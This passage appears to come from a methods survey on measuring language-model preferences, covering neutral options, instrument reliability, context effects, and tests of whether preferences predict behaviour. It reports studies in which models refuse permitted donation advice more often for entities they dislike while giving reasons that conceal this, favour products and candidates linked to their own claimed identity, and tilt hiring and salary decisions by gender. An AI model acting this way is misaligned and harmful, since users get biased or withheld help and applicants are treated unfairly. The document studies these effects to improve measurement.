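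A threshold that large looks more like a rule against ranking lives by nationality than a failure to notice a small difference. Training may have taught GPT-4o to call lives equal whenever the answer options allow it. This rule would then determine the answer on the five-point scale, and a weaker tendency would determine it on the four-point scale. The two explanations predict the same answers here, but they could predict different ones if the researcher varied the number of lives on each side.

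Varying the options can also reveal a weak preference without forcing a choice. Suppose a model says it has no preference between two portfolios. The researcher raises the safer one's return until the model chooses it, which takes 0.5 percentage points. The researcher then resets the returns and raises the riskier one's until the model chooses that, which takes 1.1 points. If the model had no lean, the two figures would be about equal. Half their difference, 0.3 points, measures its lean towards the safer portfolio, and half their sum, 0.8 points, measures its threshold for stating a preference.

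### Reading the choices that remain

A researcher might offer a neutral answer and then analyse only the trials in which the language model took a side. The threshold model predicts that a preference of 60 per cent in a forced choice will look stronger in these trials, rising to 69 per cent at high thresholds. Davidson's rival model (1970) predicts that it will stay at 60 per cent. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as gated, because it separates the chance of a tie (here, a neutral answer) from which side wins when there is no tie.

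Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this by adding "Prefer not to answer" to their comparisons. They report that the option rarely changed the gap between the two sides by more than 5 points among the remaining answers, but for gender the gap changed by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. Some gaps widened, as the threshold model predicts. When GPT-OSS 120B had to say which of two groups was more likely to have made a toxic remark, the gap was 85 points. With the neutral option, it declined 48 per cent of the time, and the gap in its other answers was almost 100 points.

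On BBQ, a social stereotype benchmark, the gap shrank by at least 5 points in nine of the ten models, which fits neither account. The models declined to answer between 80 and 99.7 per cent of these questions, so few choices were left. They may also have declined most often on the questions where they would otherwise have followed a stereotype. How often a model declines is therefore a poor measure of how even-handed it is.

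The label on the neutral answer matters too. "No preference" means the options are equal, but a model with a strong preference can truthfully answer "Prefer not to answer". *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and offered both "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. These two answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of replies. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", which suggests it would take a side if it knew more about the situation.

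Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of 16 values, based on abstract comparisons, with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when neither part allowed neutral answers and about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons did. The researchers ranked the values using only decisive answers, so the neutral option removed close comparisons in which a forced answer carried little information. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values reliably.

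Survey researchers have not settled how to interpret middle answers from people either. Offering a middle answer increases the number of neutral responses, and *Middle alternatives revisited* gives two possible explanations. Questions without a middle answer may push neutral people into taking sides, or a middle answer may let people with a slight lean avoid the effort of choosing. Others may pick the middle to avoid admitting they have no opinion, so the survey asked everyone who chose it whether that was the reason. The article also cites an experiment that asked people in the middle which way they leaned. Counting those leans made the measure less valid, so a forced answer may not always reveal something the neutral answer had hidden.

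### Five instruments on the same outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how much the choice of instrument matters in model welfare research. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they used different models, outcomes and instruments. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models through five instruments, with five repeats. The outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and memory across conversations.

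| Instrument | The model's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two described outcomes | Utility from Thurstone's model |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points while a numbered cost or reward changes | Level at which it stops |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the levels in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |
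| Self-prediction | Predict which of two outcomes it will pick | Utility from Thurstone's model |

Of the 3,000 planned scores, 158 were missing. Hung's analysis of variance required a score in every cell, so the balanced analysis included only the five models with complete data: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The five kinds of score have different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument. This preserves the pattern across the 15 outcomes but removes any overall difference in level. Hung then divided the variance as follows.

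| Source of variance | Component | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | A pattern shared by all models and instruments |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | A pattern shared by all models, but specific to one instrument |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | A model's own pattern, stable across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | A model's own pattern, specific to one instrument |
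| Residual | 0.3279 | Variation between repeats |

Excluding the residual, 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguishes one model's pattern from another's depends on the instrument (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)).

Generalisability theory, a branch of measurement statistics from the 1960s, turns these components into a measure of reliability. The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that would be reproduced with a fresh draw of instruments and repeats. With I instruments and R repeats,

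G = 0.0279 / [0.0279 + 0.1963/I + 0.3279/(I × R)]

With five instruments and five repeats, the two error terms are 0.0393 and 0.0131, so G is 0.0279/0.0803, or 0.348. With one instrument and one repeat, G is 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.051.

| Instruments | Repeats | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.124 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.415 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
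| 38 | 5 | 0.80 |

Doubling the number of instruments halves both error terms in the formula, while doubling the repeats halves only the last term, which was already the smaller one. The same arithmetic applied one level lower, where extra prompts were more useful than extra answers to one prompt.

### How far to trust the estimate

The instruments differ in precision, which could make them appear to disagree even if they measured the same thing. To check this, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single profile that determined its scores on all five instruments. In these simulations, the share of model-specific variance that appeared to depend on the instrument averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2 per cent. The share in the real data was far higher, at 87.6 per cent, and stayed between 78 and 93 per cent when Hung dropped any one model or instrument.

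The coefficient of 0.348 is much less certain. Under the usual normality assumptions, the published components imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.58. The interval is wide because the component for a model's own stable pattern is small and comes from only five models. The projection of 38 instruments is therefore also rough.

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome separately. Only human oversight, at 0.894, exceeded 0.80, the level researchers conventionally require for decisions about individual cases. Accepting criticism came next at 0.769. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, Hung could not detect any stable difference between models. The oversight result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 15 outcomes tested, but with only five models its interval still runs from about 0.60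 to 0.99.

Hung did the work in a short research sprint and collected all the main data in 102 minutes. The missing scores were concentrated in three models. Hermes 3 lost 114 of its 375 scores, mostly because its replies hit the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 39 and refused 18 per cent of the questions, and every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Llama 3.1 70B lost only about five scores, but the method required Hung to leave it out too. Hung could have kept it by using a mixed-effects model, which can handle missing scores.

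Gemini, one of the remaining models, gave zero as its answer to 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions, so its profile on that instrument was almost flat. Standardising a nearly flat profile magnifies its small differences, which probably added to the apparent disagreement between instruments.

The verbal ramp's scores may also run in the wrong direction. Hung oriented all the scores so that higher values meant greater willingness to accept an outcome, yet two of the ten correlations between instruments were negative, and both involved this ramp. Hung had to write its wording for favourable outcomes because the original study covered only unfavourable ones. A complete reversal is unlikely, since the verbal and numerical ramps correlated at 0.86, and reversing one of them would make that −0.86. But the scores for favourable outcomes alone could still be reversed.

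A more basic limit is that each instrument had only one set of wordings, so the 87.6 per cent combines the effect of the format with the effect of Hung's wording. Averaging over rewordings within each instrument might have reduced it. There is some evidence that the format accounts for much of the disagreement. Forced choice and self-prediction, which are similar formats, had a correlation of 0.99, while forced choice and the numerical ramp had a correlation of 0.01. These correlations come from profiles averaged over all the models, so they don't show how much wording affects the differences between models.

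### Tendencies that all models share

The generalisability coefficient describes how reliably a study can tell models apart. If every model picked the safer of two portfolios 60 per cent of the time under every instrument, the coefficient would be zero because the models would not differ, even though their preference was perfectly stable. The zero coefficients for four of Hung's outcomes are therefore not evidence that models are indifferent to those outcomes. The coefficient of 0.894 for human oversight shows only that the instruments rank models similarly by how readily they accept oversight, not that models want it.

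In Hung's data, the pattern shared by all models had a variance of 0.1883, almost seven times the 0.0279 for patterns specific to one model. The same kind of formula can estimate how well the shared ranking of outcomes would generalize to new instruments and models. With five models and five repeats, the coefficient is about 0.71 for five instruments and 0.34 for one. The 0.71 is probably too high, because the five instruments include two pairs of near-copies, and agreement within a pair counts as agreement between instruments.

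A shift that affects every pair equally still matters when testing whether a choice rate differs from 50 per cent. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalisability theory, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things measured, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower them all equally. Suppose one format adds 10 points to the choice rate of the first-named option in every pair. The pairs keep their order, so the relative error is zero, but a rate of 45 per cent becomes 55 and the apparent preference reverses. Hung's standardisation removes such shifts before the analysis, so the coefficient does not measure them.

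### Rewording compared with a change of context

Changing the task around a question can change a model's choices even when the question format stays the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested choices among countries and among outcomes in five deployment contexts. In four of them, a line before the question said the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing. In the fifth, the model saw only the question.

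Changing the context significantly shifted Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of countries in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. The paraphrasing figure is 3 comparisons out of 30, and a test at the 5 per cent level would give about 1.5 by chance. Changing the temperature gave 8 significant shifts in 150, with about 7.5 expected by chance, so neither paraphrasing nor temperature had a clearly detectable effect. An average over paraphrases would have had a small margin of error but missed most of the variation.

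The contexts also changed how much one outcome was worth in terms of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the difference between typical contexts. The average ratio between two contexts was 1.55. Some rankings also reversed. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and bare-question contexts.

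All five models favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question than they did on average over the contexts, and favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script. The bare question is therefore a context of its own, and averaging over a hundred rewordings of it gives a result for that context only, which may not be typical.

### When a context is a reason to choose differently

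Some changes of context should change a choice. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding person who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. They took 302 moral dilemmas and made up to three changes to each: spelling out the benefit of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

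For each dilemma, the researchers calculated Scherrer and colleagues' marginal action likelihood, the average over question forms and orders, then subtracted the original dilemma's figure from the altered one's. The averaging removes much of the effect of question form before they measure the effect of context. Across 22 models, the added details mostly made breaking the rule 5 to 15 points more likely. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were 8 points for the stated benefit, 11 for the vivid suffering and 12 for the close relationship.

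Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be to these details. A legal assistant might need to apply a rule consistently, while a personal assistant might need to take relationships into account. The three kinds of detail also differ in how well they justify changing an answer. Replacing hostages with the decision-maker's family changes the facts. Adding "terrified screams" to a kidnapping mostly makes vivid what the reader could already infer, so someone could reasonably call the resulting shift a framing effect, even though people's answers shift too.

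The study did not test morally irrelevant details, such as a sentence about the weather, so some of the shift could come from adding text of any kind. A researcher could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to each dilemma and subtract its effect.

Questions with factual answers provide another control. A news article and a video script should give the same answer about which of two countries has the higher life expectancy. Yet *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found significant shifts in 31 per cent of comparisons on factual questions, compared with 40 per cent on subjective ones such as which country has "better vibes". The factual shifts were small, but they cannot all be sensible responses to the task. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 places on factual questions and 1.9 on subjective ones. On subjective questions, a model writing for Reddit may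 be predicting what its readers would say, and the study does not distinguish this from a change in the model's own preference.

A workable rule is to average over contexts only if switching between them would give someone with fixed preferences no reason to choose differently. An investor who needs the money next year has more reason to pick the safer portfolio than one who will not touch it for 40 years. Neither has a reason to choose differently because the question is in a spreadsheet instead of an email. A researcher can therefore average over spreadsheets and emails, but should report the two investors separately. If a model picks the safer portfolio 85 per cent of the time for the first investor and 35 per cent for the second, the average is 60 per cent, which looks like a weak preference for safety even though the model has a clear and sensible tendency in each case.

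## Tendencies found by pooling many prompts, and whether they predict behaviour

Many language models favour whichever AI model the prompt identifies them as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* measured this tendency with about 41,000 queries in 72 experiments. Some of the preferences it found are nearly unanimous and others are weak, so the data show how much rewording affects each kind.

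### Self-preference in word association

In the main task, the model gets a list of 16 words, half good ("joy") and half bad ("agony"), and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. The score is the share of words where the model gives a good word its own name or a bad word the rival's. The researchers varied the order of the words, counterbalanced the order of the names, and treated each response as one observation.

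| Model, setting and rival | Responses | Rate for own name | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on its website, against GPT | 80 | 97.0% | 95.0 to 98.9 |
| GPT-4o on its website, against Claude | 80 | 90.1% | 85.1 to 95.1 |
| GPT-4o through the API, told nothing, against Gemini | 240 | 52.7% | 46.7 to 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it is Gemini, against GPT | 240 | 98.9% | 98.0 to 99.8 |
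| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it is ChatGPT, against GPT | 240 | 55.6% | 50.0 to 61.2 |

Most of GPT-4o's individual responses were lopsided, with 125 favouring GPT and 114 favouring Gemini, even though its rate of 52.7 per cent looks like indifference. Through the API, GPT-4o often failed to identify which model it was, and giving it that information restored the strong preference.

The last row is borderline. Gemini favoured its real name in 137 responses and favoured GPT in 101, a difference that is significant in a sign test (p = 0.023) but not quite in a t-test (p = 0.051). Treating all 3,840 words as independent would have given a z of about 7.

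The original instructions included the sentence "Please do not answer randomly". When the researchers removed it, Gemini's rate in the same condition fell from 55.6 to 43.4 per cent (p = 0.018), a preference for the other name. The average over the two wordings is 49.5 per cent. When GPT-4o was told its true identity, the same edit only lowered its rate from 94.3 to 92.3 per cent. The researchers ran the edited version at least four months after the original, so a change in Google's service may have contributed to Gemini's reversal.

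### A rate of 60.6 per cent

The same study tested whether self-preference affects advice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. The candidate praised one AI model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one model or the other. Both models rated both versions of every story, sometimes under their real identity and sometimes under the other model's. The experiment collected 11,520 responses. It used all 24 possible question orders but only one wording of each story.

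The researchers calculated how often a randomly drawn rating of one version would beat a randomly drawn rating of the other. The version that matched the model's assigned identity won 70.6 per cent of these comparisons for GPT-4o and 60.6 per cent for Gemini. The models never chose between two versions directly.

Separating the two identities shows where these figures come from. The calculation is the same as for swapping the order of two options.

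| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the version matching its real name, when told the truth | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| The same rate, when told it is the rival | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Average of the two rates | 48.2% | 39.5% |
| Half the difference between them (points) | 20.6 | 10.6 |

The last row is the effect of the assigned identity, and adding 50 gives the published rates. The assigned identity had a modest effect on Gemini, about half the size of its effect on GPT-4o. When told its real identity, Gemini had no overall lean, because a lean of about 10 points against the Gemini versions cancelled the effect. Gemini might have leaned against them because it viewed the rival models as better. A researcher who tested Gemini only under its real name would have missed both tendencies.

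For the stories and rivals tested, the published intervals for the separate conditions imply a range of about 59 to 62 per cent around Gemini's 60.6 per cent. Treating the six combinations of story and rival as a sample from a larger set widens the range to about 55 to 66 per cent.

A rate can also be large when the ratings barely differ. GPT-4o gave the candidate who praised GPT an average rating of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. Its ratings varied so little that this 0.19-point gap produced a rate of 72 per cent. Slightly better experience might easily make up the gap for the candidate who praised Gemini.

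### Task preferences under two response formats

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do, using five templates for each comparison. The twelve tasks included designing a deep-sea creature, writing a guide to making a deadly opioid, doing anything the model liked, and doing nothing. The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each task a rating, with "doing nothing" set to zero. The difference between two tasks' ratings is the log-odds of choosing one over the other.

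Each task's rating had the same sign for both models, whether they answered freely or had to return a structured choice. The sizes of the ratings were less stable, and for some tasks the intervals for the two formats did not overlap. One reason is that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely.

Agreement on sign is an easy test here, because few comparisons with doing nothing were likely to be close. Ten of the twelve tasks were the five that Claude Opus 4 liked most and the five it liked least in an earlier ranking. The experimenter calculated the intervals by resampling responses, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of templates.

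The experiment then offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating roughly followed the sum of its tasks' ratings, with one exception. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If ratings added up, two tasks that were each better than nothing would be better still together. This need not be incoherent, since a person might be glad to do one chore but not two.

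### Small tilts in hiring

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The test covered 70 professions and used every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so a better CV could not favour either gender. Over more than 30,000 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and all 22 chose her more often than the man.

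If every decision were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 56.3 to 57.5. The true uncertainty is larger because the decisions share CVs, professions and models.

Nobody could notice such a tilt by reading a few decisions, especially if the order in which the man and woman appear also matters, as Rozado found. If order had an effect of 15 points, about twice the gender tilt, the model would choose the woman only 42 per cent of the time when the man came first.

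The direction of the tilt can reverse on a different task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six demographic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. In all ten combinations of model and evaluator role, the male versions received higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or roughly $800 to $2,300 on a salary of $80,000. The gap remained across 48 versions of the analysis.

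The two studies differ in the cues they changed as well as in the outcome. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns, affiliations and gender-coded descriptions as well as names, so their result combines the effects of several cues. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how a task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. A model could prefer women in a direct choice and still recommend lower salaries for them, so an auditor needs to test the specific decision that an employer will delegate to the model.

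### Moral preferences that disappeared

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, give an example of a large dataset that appeared to show preferences the models did not have. They re-tested an experiment by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto's prompts offered two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and varied nine features, including the number, age and sex of the people involved.

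With 50,000 scenarios, they reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly. The model seemed to favour saving more people, men, and people of high status. But when they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of its preferences reversed, and the model chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer.

Such a lock should have produced an even split on every feature. It did not, because the program that wrote the scenarios had put the options in an unbalanced order. In scenarios about numbers, for example, the first option saved more people 75 per cent of the time. If s is that share and c is the rate at which a model picks the first option regardless of content, then

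apparent rate of saving more people = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)

A model that always picks the second option would save the larger number of people only 25 per cent of the time, so it would appear to strongly prefer saving fewer. In scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always had the same label, so the data could not separate a moral preference from a preference for the label.

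Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested more models. For the OLMo models, the apparent effects of many features were close to zero. But one version of OLMo shows that a model can have a real preference despite a strong order effect. It chose "Case 2" in 99 per cent of all scenarios. In about 25,000 scenarios with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, it chose "Case 1" only 237 times, each time saving the passengers.

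Those 237 choices raise the overall rate of saving passengers by only about 1 point, from 50 to 51 per cent, while the position effect is about 49 points. But if preference and position add in log-odds, as in the earlier derivation, the lack of any exceptions in the other direction implies a preference of at least 2.2, which would mean saving the passengers at least about 90 per cent of the time if there were no position effect. Balancing the order removed false preferences from the data, but the average rate still understated the strength of this one.

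Larger models depended less on labels. Llama 3.1 70B chose "Case 1" 46 per cent of the time and "Case 2" 53 per cent, with the rest invalid. Only 12.6 per cent of its answers stayed the same across all 16 forms of the prompt. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets.

Oh and Demberg infer from the low consistency that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That conclusion is too strong, because their test requires all 16 answers to match. A model that independently gave its preferred answer 88 per cent of the time on each form would pass only about 13 per cent of the time. Oh and Demberg also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some changes in the answers were noise. The balanced dataset is much better evidence against Takemoto's findings than the models' failure to give 16 matching answers.

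### Predicting advice and refusals

The experiments so far measure tendencies with artificial questions or simulated decisions. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tests whether preferences measured in one set of conversations predict what models do in others. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, did not name the five models they tested, which they ran at a temperature of 1 with as little reasoning as possible.

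The researchers first asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 potential donation recipients. They presented each of the 2,556 pairs five times, with the order counterbalanced, making 12,780 comparisons per model. They used the choices to give every entity an Elo score, a chess rating that rises when a player beats strong opponents. In separate queries, the models ranked 36 of the entities from most to least preferred. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, the researchers also asked for alphabetical rankings, which the models produced almost perfectly and which were unrelated to the preference rankings.

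The researchers then compared the preferences with several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to advise on donations | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
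| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less in one, no clear relation in two |
| Refusing those reading questions | More refusals for less-preferred entities in one model, fewer in one, no clear relation in one; two never refused |
| Completing agent tasks to benefit an entity | No significant relation in any model |

The advice results are the strongest but also the least surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions about the same pairs. Pairwise preferences matched pairwise advice more closely than they matched the models' direct rankings, so much of the agreement may come from the shared format. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their preferences. Dividing a sum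 of money is a more demanding test, and the correlations remained high.

Refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. For this test, the researchers removed the text they had used elsewhere to encourage an answer. They repeated each query until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. Two disliked entities together led to more refusals than the sum of their separate effects would predict. The pattern held when the researchers excluded queries that were never answered, although they had to drop one model from this check because 37 per cent of its queries fell into that group.

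The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with the entity. In three models, 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the least-preferred entities described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the most-preferred. A user who received a single refusal could not tell from it that refusals were more likely for some entities than for others.

### Why prediction failed for performance

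The reading test used BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. In the model where preference and accuracy were most strongly related, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least-preferred entities to 89.5 for its most-preferred, about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation was 0.64, but a correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that a positive result in two of the five models would count only as weak evidence.

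The agent experiments compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite. The models attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench, five times for each entity. If a model solved about half the tasks and every attempt were independent, the experiments could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. They would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, so these results rule out only large effects.

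Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user wants a task done well. The preferences may instead be shallow associations from training data, which can affect how a model ranks a list of names but have little influence on its work. If helpfulness training suppresses the preferences, they should have more effect in models with less of that training, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also did not change any preferences to see whether behaviour changed too, so a third factor, such as how reputable an entity seems, may explain both the preferences and the advice.

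The study provides little evidence about weak preferences. Five answers per pair are too few to distinguish a rate of 60 per cent from 50, and, as with Mazeika and colleagues' rankings, a high correlation is little evidence about close pairs. To test weak preferences, a researcher could select pairs with rates of 55 to 65 per cent, confirm those rates with new prompts, and count how often the model's advice favours the option it chose more often.

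### General principles and specific choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found much less agreement between what models say and what they choose. They borrowed a distinction from economics, where stated preferences are what people report and revealed preferences are what their choices imply. Their 23 base questions each asked about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Ten paraphrases of each question gave the rate at which a model endorsed the principle. The researchers then measured how often the model followed it in specific scenarios, and took the absolute difference:

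D = |rate in scenarios − rate in general questions|

The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was excluded because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even though it took sides in specific scenarios.

Some of this difference is sampling noise. If a model followed a principle half the time in both settings, and each rate came from ten answers, the two rates would still differ by 0.18 on average. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so averaging over questions does not cancel the noise. But noise of this size is too small to explain averages above 0.35.

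The scenarios also changed more than the wording. GPT agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one person for five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five. It refused when swerving would kill two. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone can without contradiction accept one death to save five and reject two. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, while in the scenario the model had to choose a partner as "Peter". The general question is about what other people do, so the answer need not match the model's own choice.

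Comparing choices within the scenarios reveals more. As Peter, GPT chose a very attractive woman over one with a higher income. As Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the man with the higher income. When asked why, it cited compatibility and financial stability and never mentioned gender. Paraphrasing the general question would not have uncovered this difference, because only the specific choice involved gender.

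Both studies tested whether one kind of answer predicts another, but the two kinds differed much more in Gu and colleagues' study. Slama and colleagues kept the same entities and changed the task, while Gu and colleagues moved from an abstract principle to a particular case with new facts. Prediction seems to work best when the new question resembles the old one, so a preference measured in one setting needs to be tested again in any other setting where someone wants to rely on it.

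An alternative is to measure the tendency in the task itself. *IssueBench* (2025) turns requests for writing help from real conversations into 3,916 templates. Combining these with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, gives 2,490,576 prompts, or 11,748 for each issue. *IssueBench* defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance. A bias measured this way describes behaviour in writing assistance, although it may not carry over to other uses.

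### A million decisions and one decision

At the rate Rozado found, a million decisions between similar candidates would select 138,000 more women than men. If a thousand recruiters each had a slight bias of their own, many of the biases would cancel, but if they all used the same model, the same bias would affect every decision.

The tilt towards women is a poor guide to any single decision. Always predicting that the woman would win would be right 56.9 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A man who lost to a woman also cannot conclude that his name was the reason. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped, so the pairs that the woman won both times must outnumber those that the man won both times by 13.8 per cent of all pairs. At least 24 per cent of the men's losses therefore came from pairs that the woman won with either CV. Some of those double wins would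 have happened by chance, and the overall rate cannot identify which losses the names caused.

The effect over a million decisions also depends on how evenly matched the candidates are. A rate of 56.9 per cent corresponds to a tilt of 0.28 in log-odds. Suppose one candidate in each pair is clearly better, enough to win 95 per cent of the time without gender bias, and is equally often a man or a woman. With the same tilt, women win 51.3 per cent of the decisions, and the gap over a million falls from 138,000 to about 25,000. An auditor who tests only evenly matched CVs measures the tilt where it has the greatest effect, so they need to know how often real applicants are that close before estimating how many outcomes it changes.
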